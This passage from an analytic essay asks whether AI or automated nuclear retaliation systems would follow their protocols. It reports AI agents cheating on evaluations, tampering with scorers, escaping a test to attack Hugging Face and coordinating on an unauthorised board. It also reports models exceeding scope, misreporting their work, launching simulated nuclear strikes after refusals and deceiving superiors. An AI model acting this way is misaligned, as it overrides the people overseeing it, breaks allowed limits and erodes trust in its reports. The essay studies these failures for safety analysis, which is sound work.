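The other failures are what we would expect if a machine only applies its rule. Such a machine will treat a Tornado jet as a missile whenever the jet meets the definition of one, and it will push down the nose of a climbing airliner if the sensor reading calls for it. The 737 MAX crashes and the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 killed 349 people in total without any machine disobeying its instructions. Four famous cases can't show how common each kind of failure is, but better obedience would not have prevented most of the deaths in them.

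A retaliation system could fail in each of these ways. Its launch rule could cover a terrorist bomb that its designers never meant it to answer. It could treat silence as a sign that the leaders are dead. Or, as at Knight, a technician could leave an old version of the launch conditions on one computer. A less obvious danger, illustrated by Dhahran, is that operators might test the system for hours at a time and then keep it switched on throughout a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, about three times as long as the battery at Dhahran had been running.

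### Learning from failures

Engineers corrected most of these faults, which supports the argument that automated systems become very safe as they mature. But the engineers needed real failures to make those corrections.

| Case | Failures before the correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | Signs of trouble in Israel, then one missed Scud and 28 deaths | New software that compensated for the clock error |
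| Patriot in 2003 | Two aircraft shot down and three deaths | The Air Force took over the authority to fire; the Army later changed training and oversight |
| 737 MAX | One flight that landed safely, then two crashes and 346 deaths | Software that compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep |
| Knight Capital | One morning and over $460 million | Knight shut the software down; the firm did not survive on its own |

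The Army learned of the fault two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. Israeli crews had recorded their Patriots' performance and found that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. American commanders had decided not to use such recorders for fear of shutting the system down. Army officials received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

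*Machine Failing* attributes accidents like this to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write down the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence, so soldiers can comment only once changes have become expensive. The article contends that changes in the Army's organisation and culture could not have prevented the Dhahran failure. That seems too strong. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so a message telling crews to restart it every few hours would have been enough. The article's main point is still relevant, because the soldiers who use a weapon are the people most likely to notice that its designers have misunderstood its job, and nobody uses a retaliation system until it is needed.

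Known faults can go unfixed. The friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly in many exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had made a lasting repair. Hawley had warned in a 1992 working paper about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Even after the corrections, similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Misidentification also occurs with other systems. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025).

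Corrections can also create new faults. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby was a sensible response to the loss of the Tornado, but it made an order to get ready the same as an order to fire. At Knight, the attempted fix spread the error from one server to eight. Unlike an airline or an army that discovers its first correction was wrong, a state that has just launched its missiles by mistake probably can't try another.

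The successful corrections often worked by giving control back to people. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement in Patriot. The new MCAS does nothing if the readings from its two sensors differ by too much, and the pilots fly the aircraft without it. This is a good solution because an airliner can fly safely without MCAS. A Dead Hand cannot rely on this fallback, because the people who would take over may be dead.

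Part of Hawley's account favours using automation in nuclear war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He considers a high level of automation appropriate there, because Safeguard faced fewer ambiguous objects than Patriot and the country would have accepted much greater risks in a nuclear war. But Safeguard was a defence against incoming missiles, so firing on a false alarm would have wasted interceptors, though nuclear-armed ones, whereas a retaliation system that made the same mistake would start a nuclear war.

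Operators could run the retaliation system for years with a person making every decision, as Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode would allow, and correct it whenever its recommendation was wrong. This would probably reveal many faults, just as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to repairs without causing a war. But almost all of the experience would come from days without an attack, so operators would learn little about how the system behaves after nuclear explosions have destroyed some of its sensors and cut its links to the capital. Engineers can simulate those conditions only in the forms they think of, and Patriot's designers did not anticipate that a battery would run for 100 hours.

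## Does a trained AI system follow a protocol at all?

After the Patriot, 737 MAX and Knight Capital failures, investigators could find the written rule or fault responsible and explain what it had done. Nobody can do this in the same way for a trained system, so it is much less safe to assume that such a system at least carries out its instructions.

### Exact arithmetic, unwritten rules

Take a program that has to tell missile launches from other sources of heat. In a rule-based version, a programmer might write that a source counts as a launch if it is brighter than one fixed value and rises faster than another. To make a trained version, engineers collect examples with the right answers attached and choose a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A very small one would be

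score = *a* × brightness + *b* × speed + *c*,

where a score above 0 means "launch". Suppose training starts with *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = −1. A real launch with brightness 3 and speed 1 then scores 0.6 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.3, which is the wrong answer. A simple training procedure corrects this by adding a twentieth of each input to its parameter, and a twentieth to *c*. The parameters become 0.35, 0.15 and −0.95, and the same launch scores 1.05 + 0.15 − 0.95 = 0.25. The procedure goes through the examples again and again until few errors remain.

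With three parameters, an engineer can read the result and see that brightness counts for more than twice as much as speed. A large language model has billions of parameters. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (*Texas National Security Review*), points out that training is still a way of programming a computer. People can, at least in principle, trace how conventional software gets from input to output. With an advanced trained system, they can look up every parameter but generally cannot turn the numbers into a rule that a person would understand. They can see which inputs tend to go with which outputs, but that doesn't explain why the system reached a particular conclusion.

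A trained AI system follows a protocol in the weakest sense, which is that the computer executes its code exactly. The same input gives the same output every time, unless the designers add a random draw, as chatbot makers usually do. But the code consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add, and no line in it refers to a launch. Samuel assumed that the programmer specifies the rules, whereas the programmer of a trained system specifies the examples and the training procedure, and training produces the rule.

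A language model takes a protocol written in plain English as one input among others, such as a user's request, an error message or a note from another program. The model's parameters combine these inputs, and how much weight the protocol gets depends on what the training rewarded. It usually gets a lot, since customers wouldn't pay for systems that routinely ignored instructions, but nothing in the design guarantees that it will outweigh the other inputs.

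### Two ways to learn the wrong thing

One way training goes wrong is specification gaming, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a famous example from a decade ago, in which a program was trained to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, so it learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

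Like the racing boat, a warning system could score well without doing what its designers intended. Suppose they score it by the share of days it labels correctly, and an attack happens on one day in 100,000. A system that always answers "no attack" would be right on 99.999 percent of days. Designers know about this problem and give missed attacks extra weight, but they then have to decide how much weight to give.

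Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the scoring is sound. The system learns an aim that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it in other situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an early example in 2022. They trained a program on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still jumped over obstacles as well as before, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

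More varied training helps with this, but only if someone thinks of the right variation. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin because they knew where it had been. A nuclear warning system has to learn about full attacks from simulations, and if every simulated attack begins with missiles over the North Pole, the system may learn to recognise the route rather than the attack. It would then pass every test that uses the same simulator.

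These two examples are old, and both systems were tiny by current standards. But the problem was still clearly present in 2026, even though newer models are far more capable and much better at understanding what people ask for.

### When the score depends on the cheating

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task rules out. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

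| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's abilities. They are more useful as evidence about instructions. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data at all for several of the long tasks, which means that every attempt it had on those tasks involved cheating. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says that it did not change any conclusions.)

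The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also reported in July that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests. AISI counts as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal, which is close to breaking a protocol.

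A classifier that takes in sensor data and returns one label can't cheat like this. Its testers would still share METR's difficulty, because they couldn't tell from a high score how the system achieved it. A classifier that relied on some quirk of the simulator would score well in testing but could fail in the first real attack.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were language models that act through software tools over many steps. They were supposed to work separately, without open internet access, to find weaknesses in software OpenAI supplied for the test.

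Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the reasoning they wrote as they worked, the agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

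OpenAI's account helps to explain why the agents went so far. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Most of them had already got the answer they needed by cheating, but they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Some kept working on the attack for days, although this gained them nothing.

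This was specification gaming that did not even raise the score, so it served neither what OpenAI wanted nor what OpenAI had told the computer to reward. It looks more like habits carried over from training, and OpenAI found some evidence for that. Attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training had reinforced them. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. This carryover is close to goal misgeneralisation, although OpenAI does not use the term.

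The agents responded to instructions in different ways. Some read the message board and wrote that they would not take part. One paused because it recognised that the user had not asked for an attack on an outside company. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A missile crew checks the codes on a launch order to guard against this kind of mistake. Engineers can put a similar check around a language model, but they would have to build it in ordinary rule-based software, because the model itself may accept a message that merely reads like an order.

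Instructions and surrounding software also made a very large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. This is evidence against the view that trained systems ignore what people tell them. But the result covers only the situations OpenAI tested, and even a hundredfold reduction does not eliminate the behavior.

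The incident is poor evidence about everyday use, because OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards and the task was to break into systems. The outside researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided, nearly all from a single week, and they did not assess the safeguards. The incident is even weaker evidence about a missile-warning classifier, which works alone, without tools, and has no task that lasts for days. The agents' persistence is probably the part most relevant to nuclear retaliation, because their makers had trained them to get things done, while a retaliation system should do nothing on almost every day it operates.

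### Staying in scope

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI announced that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks slip harmful code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then tightened the wording so that it allowed work only on a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets that were not on the list.

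It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgment, it sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A prime minister who writes "use your own judgment" to a submarine captain knows roughly what kind of judgment the captain has, but someone who gives a trained system the same instruction is relying on whatever judgment its training produced.

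All of this happened in a simulation, without the filters that normally block such activity, and AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment wasn't real. OpenAI, by contrast, reported better behaviour in its own tests. It said in GPT-6 Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI also reported in a separate safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

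Both sets of results may well be right, because the tasks were different. But if the ranking of two models reverses from one test to another, neither test helps much in predicting how they would behave in an untested situation, such as the first hour after a nuclear attack.

Sometimes the people writing the instructions are partly at fault. In an earlier AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network it was supposed to attack. The prompt listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not, but it did not explain how the agents could use their open internet connection. OpenAI reports in its account of outside cyber evaluations that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. This is another example of Hart's penumbra. When the wording doesn't settle a case, a language model still has to do something, and its training determines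 what it does.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Customers want a model that finishes its tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that this one was less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits.

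OpenAI had to announce an investigation into what had caused the change in GPT-6.1 Astra. If a programmer's change to a rule-based system had weakened a limit, someone could have compared the two versions and found the altered line. The press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so they don't show how often the model overstepped.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November in place of a release it had scrapped. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. A state that kept a trained system in its nuclear command would want to update it too, and each update would produce a somewhat different system that needed testing from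 the start.

A classifier faces a milder version of Jain's trade-off, between false alarms and missed attacks. Its designers can at least set that balance with a single number and measure the effect using past data.

### The narrow classifier

A defender of automation could reasonably argue that retaliation can be automated without giving a chatbot launch authority. A small trained classifier could recognise patterns in noisy sensor data, the one job that rules do badly, and written rules could do everything else. The 2026 incidents are weak evidence against this design because they all involved general-purpose models that could take many actions, and nobody can estimate from them how often a classifier would mistake a cloud for a missile.

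Like those models, though, the classifier follows a rule that nobody wrote. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, a set of informal research notes, identifies brittleness as the main technical weakness of an AI with launch authority. A brittle system cannot adapt to unusual cases that were missing from its training or to new situations, and a nuclear war would be an extremely new one.

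Lin suggests that AI is less risky in nuclear work if people have time to review its output, if they can check it against known facts, and if the rest of the system can carry on without it. People can check how well AI recognises the heat of a launch, because test launches provide real examples with known answers. Its judgements about what an enemy intends are harder to check, and Lin considers such tasks less suited to AI.

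Lin also argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the November 1979 exercise data for a real attack. That depends on where the AI got its data. An AI that read only NORAD's display could not have distinguished the exercise from an attack, but one with its own connection to the satellites could have noticed, as the officers did, that the satellite data contradicted the display.

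### Five missiles and two scenarios

Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a launch, so he either overlooks Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode or doesn't count it as serious. Their design is roughly the hybrid just described, since AI interprets the sensor data and the system then picks the closest of the president's stored responses. The second step, which sounds like the safe one, can go wrong even if the AI interprets the data perfectly.

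Suppose the president has considered two scenarios. In one, 300 warheads are heading for the country's missile silos, and he has chosen a large strike on the enemy's forces. In the other, 2 warheads are heading for a city, and he has chosen to destroy one enemy city. The sensors now report 5 missiles, all heading for silos.

Neither scenario is much like this, and which one is closer depends on how the programmers measure distance. They might use the difference between the numbers of warheads or the ratio, or they might ignore the numbers and compare only the targets. They also have to guess how many warheads each missile carries, because the scenarios are defined in warheads but the sensors detect missiles.

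| What the rule compares | Distance from the silo scenario | Distance from the city scenario | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, one warhead per missile | 295 | 3 | Destroy a city |
| Difference, ten warheads per missile | 250 | 48 | Destroy a city |
| Ratio, one warhead per missile | 60 | 2.5 | Destroy a city |
| Ratio, ten warheads per missile | 6 | 25 | Large strike on forces |
| Target only (0 if the same, 1 if different) | 0 | 1 | Large strike on forces |

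Under two of these rules, the system answers five missiles with a strike designed for 300 warheads. Under the other three, it destroys a city although no city is under attack. The president approved both responses, but not for this attack.

A better rule would combine the number and the target, but someone would have to decide how much each counts. Say the programmers assume one warhead per missile, divide the difference in numbers by 300, and add 1 if the targets don't match. The silo scenario is then 295/300 ≈ 0.983 away and the city scenario is 3/300 + 1 = 1.01 away, so the system orders the large strike. If they had added 0.95 for the wrong target, the city scenario would be only 0.96 away and the system would destroy the city. The president would probably never be asked about that number, and is even less likely to have a view on it.

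Petrov doubted his computer's warning partly because it, too, showed only five missiles. A person who sees a report that resembles no plausible attack has reason to suspect the report. A closest-match rule discards that information, because it picks whichever scenario fits better, however badly both fit.

Trained classifiers often have the same blind spot. Many end with a step that turns raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two scenarios whose raw scores are *x* and *y*, the percentage for the first is

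*e*^*x* ÷ (*e*^*x* + *e*^*y*).

Scores of 10 and 7 give the first scenario about 95 percent. So do scores of −4 and −7, because only the difference between the scores matters. An officer who reads "95 percent" on a screen would probably think the evidence fits the scenario very well, but the evidence could fit both scenarios poorly.

### None of these

Any sensible designer would include a threshold, so that if no scenario is close enough, the system reports "none of these" and does nothing by itself. This would deal with the five missiles if the designer set the threshold well. Suppose the system accepts a scenario only if the numbers are within a factor of two. Five warheads are 2.5 times as many as two, so the system finds no match. If the limit were a factor of three, the system would accept the match and destroy the city.

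The distance measure also matters here. A rule that accepted any difference of up to 10 warheads would match the five missiles to the attack on the city, but it would reject an attack on the silos with 280 warheads, even though the president surely had such an attack in mind when he planned for 300.

In manual mode, "none of these" is a useful answer because the president then knows that he has to think. If he is dead, the system needs a default. If the default is to hold fire, an enemy who knew the stored scenarios could attack with 100 warheads, 50 times the smaller scenario and a third of the larger one, and the system would do nothing. If the default is some standard response, the system launches in exactly the cases that nobody planned for, and the threshold achieves very little.

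Staff could fill the gaps by storing more scenarios. If each scenario covers attacks from half to double its number of warheads, then scenarios with 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512 warheads cover every attack from 1 warhead to 1,024. The president would then have only five decisions to make. But the right response also depends on who the attacker is and what they are targeting. With four kinds of target and five possible attackers, there are 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 combinations, not counting the question of whether the attack might be an accident. A president asked to choose a response to each combination would probably leave most of the choices to his staff.

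## What have language models done when given nuclear authority in simulations?

In simulations, researchers have put general-purpose language models in the position of a national leader or a weapons officer and let them decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. This is a bolder arrangement than a small classifier surrounded by written rules. The experiments are the most direct evidence of what a trained system does with nuclear authority.

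*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), an early example, had models run invented nations in a war game. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026), most of the models escalated, some drifted into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. But a launch in such a game shows aggression rather than disobedience, because a model leading a nation has no superior. Testing whether a model obeys requires giving it an order it could break.

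### Launches with and without permission

In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) cast a model as the automated defence system of an invented country. There were two war scenarios. In one, the model's task was to defend the country's sovereignty, and in the other it was to strengthen the country's international standing by force. In each round the model wrote out its reasoning and picked one action from a list that included a drone survey, attacks ranging from a small squad to a nuclear strike, and a message asking superiors for permission to launch. A second language model then described what happened next, and about three-quarters of these updates were bad news. A run ended when the model launched a nuclear strike, or after 30 rounds. Two more scenarios had the same structure, but with gene editing on living people as the catastrophic action.

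Xu and colleagues ran 12 models 100 times in each of the four scenarios. They gave each model full authority over its weapons and told it that it did not need permission, although it should consult its superiors when in doubt. Any request to launch was refused. Most models went on to take the catastrophic action, at rates from 13 to 99 percent depending on the model and the scenario.

These rates are alarming, but many of the launches broke no order.

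| The model's position | Is a launch disobedient? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It has full authority and doesn't ask | No | The rest of the runs that ended in the catastrophic action, and in some cases all of them |
| It has full authority, asks, and gets a refusal | Yes | Between 0 and 80 percent of the runs that ended in the catastrophic action |
| It has no authority to launch without permission (GPT-4o only) | Yes | 18 launches in the defensive war scenario, none in the offensive one |

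An operator might be horrified if the model launched on its own authority, but he had delegated the decision to it. A launch after a refusal is harder to excuse. A defender could still point out that the standing instructions gave the model full authority, so it might have treated the refusal as advice.

Xu and colleagues removed this ambiguity for one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They changed its instructions so that it needed permission before any launch, and ran each scenario 1,000 times with a superior who either refused or avoided answering. In the defensive war scenario, GPT-4o launched 8 times with the superior who refused permission, 5 times without asking and 3 times after being refused. With the superior who avoided answering, it launched 10 times, 8 of them after asking.

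The written restriction therefore held in roughly 99 runs out of 100. Xu and colleagues stress the failures and correctly conclude that restrictions in ordinary language do not guarantee safety. But the same figures show that telling a model it lacks authority makes a very large difference. The launches after an evasive answer are probably the most worrying for a Dead Hand, which would operate when its superiors might be unable to answer.

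As one remedy, Xu and colleagues suggest letting the model choose freely but leaving its launch button unconnected, so that nothing happens until a person approves. This would stop every launch in the table, but it would also remove the authority that a Dead Hand is supposed to have.

In further tests, GPT-4o took the catastrophic action more often when the action was presented as more effective and when the news was worse, and less often when the described harm was greater. An operator would presumably want all of that, up to a point. But the stakes made no clear difference, even though they ranged from limiting damage to infrastructure to ensuring the people's survival. A leader who delegates a nuclear launch to ensure national survival would hardly want the model to be just as ready to launch over a power station. Giving the model an option to abandon the task reduced catastrophic choices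 considerably, but they remained frequent.

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, a superior also questioned models that had launched without asking. In the war scenarios, the models misled the superior about 40 percent of the time on average when their task was offensive and 20 percent when it was defensive. Across all the scenarios, the most common deception was blaming someone else. Operators who rely on the system's own account of a launch might therefore draw the wrong conclusions about what happened.

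### The model that never launched

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never launched in the 200 war runs, though this result is statistically compatible with a true launch rate of up to about 1.5 percent. Xu and colleagues present the model as an example to follow and argue that general-purpose models should refuse to take part in such decisions.

A system that always refused to launch would also fail an operator who wanted retaliation. It would break the protocol by holding fire when the conditions for a launch were met, just as GPT-4o broke its instructions by launching. An enemy might also discover that the system would not carry out the threatened retaliation. If the operator used a commercially available model, the enemy could buy access to it, run it through a thousand simulated attacks and find that it never fired.

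But neither war scenario began with a nuclear attack, so the experiment does not show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would refuse to retaliate against one. The defensive scenario opened with a report of enemy activity at the front, and most operators would want the model not to answer that with nuclear weapons. The model did take the catastrophic action in some of the laboratory runs, so it did not show the same restraint with every kind of disaster. An operator could not safely rely on it to fire after a real attack or to hold back after a false alarm.

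### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then declared an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the declared intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that were described only in words and ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

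In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target. All-out nuclear war was rare.

| Model | Reached tactical use | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out war | Turns on which the action matched the declared intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 50% |
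| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 75% |

The figures for nuclear use are imprecise because each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so a single case is 7 percent. The column for tactical use also counts every choice ranked higher on Payne's scale. Threats to destroy cities rank above a limited strike, so the column may include a few sides that made such threats but never launched a nuclear weapon.

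GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had more desperate scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. According to the briefing in one of these scenarios, the enemy was about to strike and success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini made its only deliberate choice of all-out war in that scenario, by the fourth turn. Although the decision was terrible, it arguably followed the briefing.

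The models also weren't disobeying when their actions differed from their declared intentions, because they made those declarations to an opponent and Payne allowed them to bluff. Claude's pattern would still trouble an operator. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its declarations 84 percent of the time. At the middle levels, where nuclear threats and limited nuclear use begin, it did more than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Schelling's argument for giving up control of a threat requires an enemy who knows what will happen if he crosses the line, and that is harder to know when a machine regularly goes further than it announced.

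### How the models handled accidents

Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even one that only sent a signal, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more violent. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended, and that side could tell its opponent in a public statement or keep quiet.

Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one, the model had chosen several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and the game raised that choice three steps to an attack on cities. In the other, it had chosen a final warning, and the game raised that one step to all-out war.

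In their private reasoning, some models planned to take advantage of accidents. Gemini wrote that an accidental escalation had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to hold on to territory. Claude considered using an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear move, since the opponent might take both for parts of one plan. Payne quotes such passages but does not count how often models admitted or hid an accident, so the passages show only that models sometimes reasoned this way. If a system accidentally fired more than intended, its operator would probably want the enemy to know at once.

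### The same decision in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a briefing affects whether a model launches nuclear weapons, an effect operators would not expect. It used nine models and four languages. Each model advised a country called Alpha in a board game about a scarce resource, and chose only the last move, after nine rounds had been played. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival had none, so launching always won the game and carried no risk. The prompt stated that the leadership expected a win, and it did not mention civilians or morality.

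The table gives the percentage of launches in English and then in Japanese for four of the models. Each figure rests on 30 runs.

| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 → 90 | 93 → 17 | 40 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 53 → 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |

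In Japanese, the Claude models often wrote about moral costs and civilian deaths, which the prompt had not raised. When Alpha was losing and could win only by launching, Opus still declined to launch in more than half of its Japanese runs, writing in one of them, "We accept defeat." In English, it nearly always won from that position. Many people would approve of the refusals, but Alpha's leadership had asked for a win.

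To find out what caused the difference, Touchent added a sentence telling Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the scenario in which Alpha was already winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 37 percent of runs when told to reason in Japanese and 93 percent when told to reason in English, so the language of the reasoning had a large effect. Adding the instruction to reason in English, though unrelated to war, also more than doubled the launch rate, which had been 40 percent with the same English prompt alone.

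Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, which could have introduced small differences in wording. Those differences can't explain the fall from 93 to 37 percent, because both conditions used the same English prompt. The effect also isn't universal, since five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

### Threats more often than strikes

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much calmer format. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding or leaving out certain sentences. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend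 not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 percent of their escalation answers. Baidu's ERNIE did so least often, and GLM, from another Chinese developer, most often. Nearly all of these choices were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

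Averaged over the models, the nuclear options made up 31 percent of answers when the model advised North Korea and about 10 percent when it advised the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a fault, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. Sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response had smaller effects than the country did. They significantly raised the nuclear share for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

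### How much the set-ups explain

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. It launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of Touchent's board game. In Payne's open-ended simulations, it reached tactical nuclear use in about one in six games. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of escalation answers. These figures are compatible because the tasks were so different, and they show that a launch rate depends on the experiment at least as much as on the model.

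Several of the experiments were designed in ways that encouraged a launch. Touchent made launching the winning move every time. In Payne's game, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and it gained more when the gap in force was wider. Xu and colleagues arranged the bad news so that a model could not fully complete its task while avoiding harm. These are reasonable ways to look for a weakness, but they can't show how often a model would launch in an ordinary crisis.

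The models' choices may also reflect role-play. Payne described one of the two leaders as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, so a model that played him that way was following instructions. Payne replies that each model kept its own habits whichever leader it played. This answers the concern about the character descriptions, but a model writing about an invented crisis may still write what would happen next in a thriller.

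The limited menus explain less of the models' behavior. Payne's models could make concessions in eight ways but used none of them in 21 games. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions, adding "None of the above" as an option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The menu therefore distorted some answers, but the models did not choose nuclear threats merely because they lacked milder options.

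A more difficult objection is that models may recognise that they are being tested. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model "This is a real-world scenario, not a simulation", but a model could reasonably doubt that when the prompt included an invented country and a numbered list of actions. Touchent called the task a game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the same decision was presented as a move in a game, all nine models answered. How real a question seems can therefore affect whether a model answers it.

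None of the four studies measured whether the models believed their scenarios, so it is unknown which way any disbelief biased the results. A model might launch more readily because it treats the deaths as fictional, or hold back because it treats the exercise as a test of its character. Rehearsals of a real retaliation system would also be tests, so good behaviour in them might not carry over to a real attack. In 1979, officers briefly mistook an exercise for an attack. A model whose only experience of nuclear war came from exercises might make the opposite mistake and treat a real attack as another exercise.

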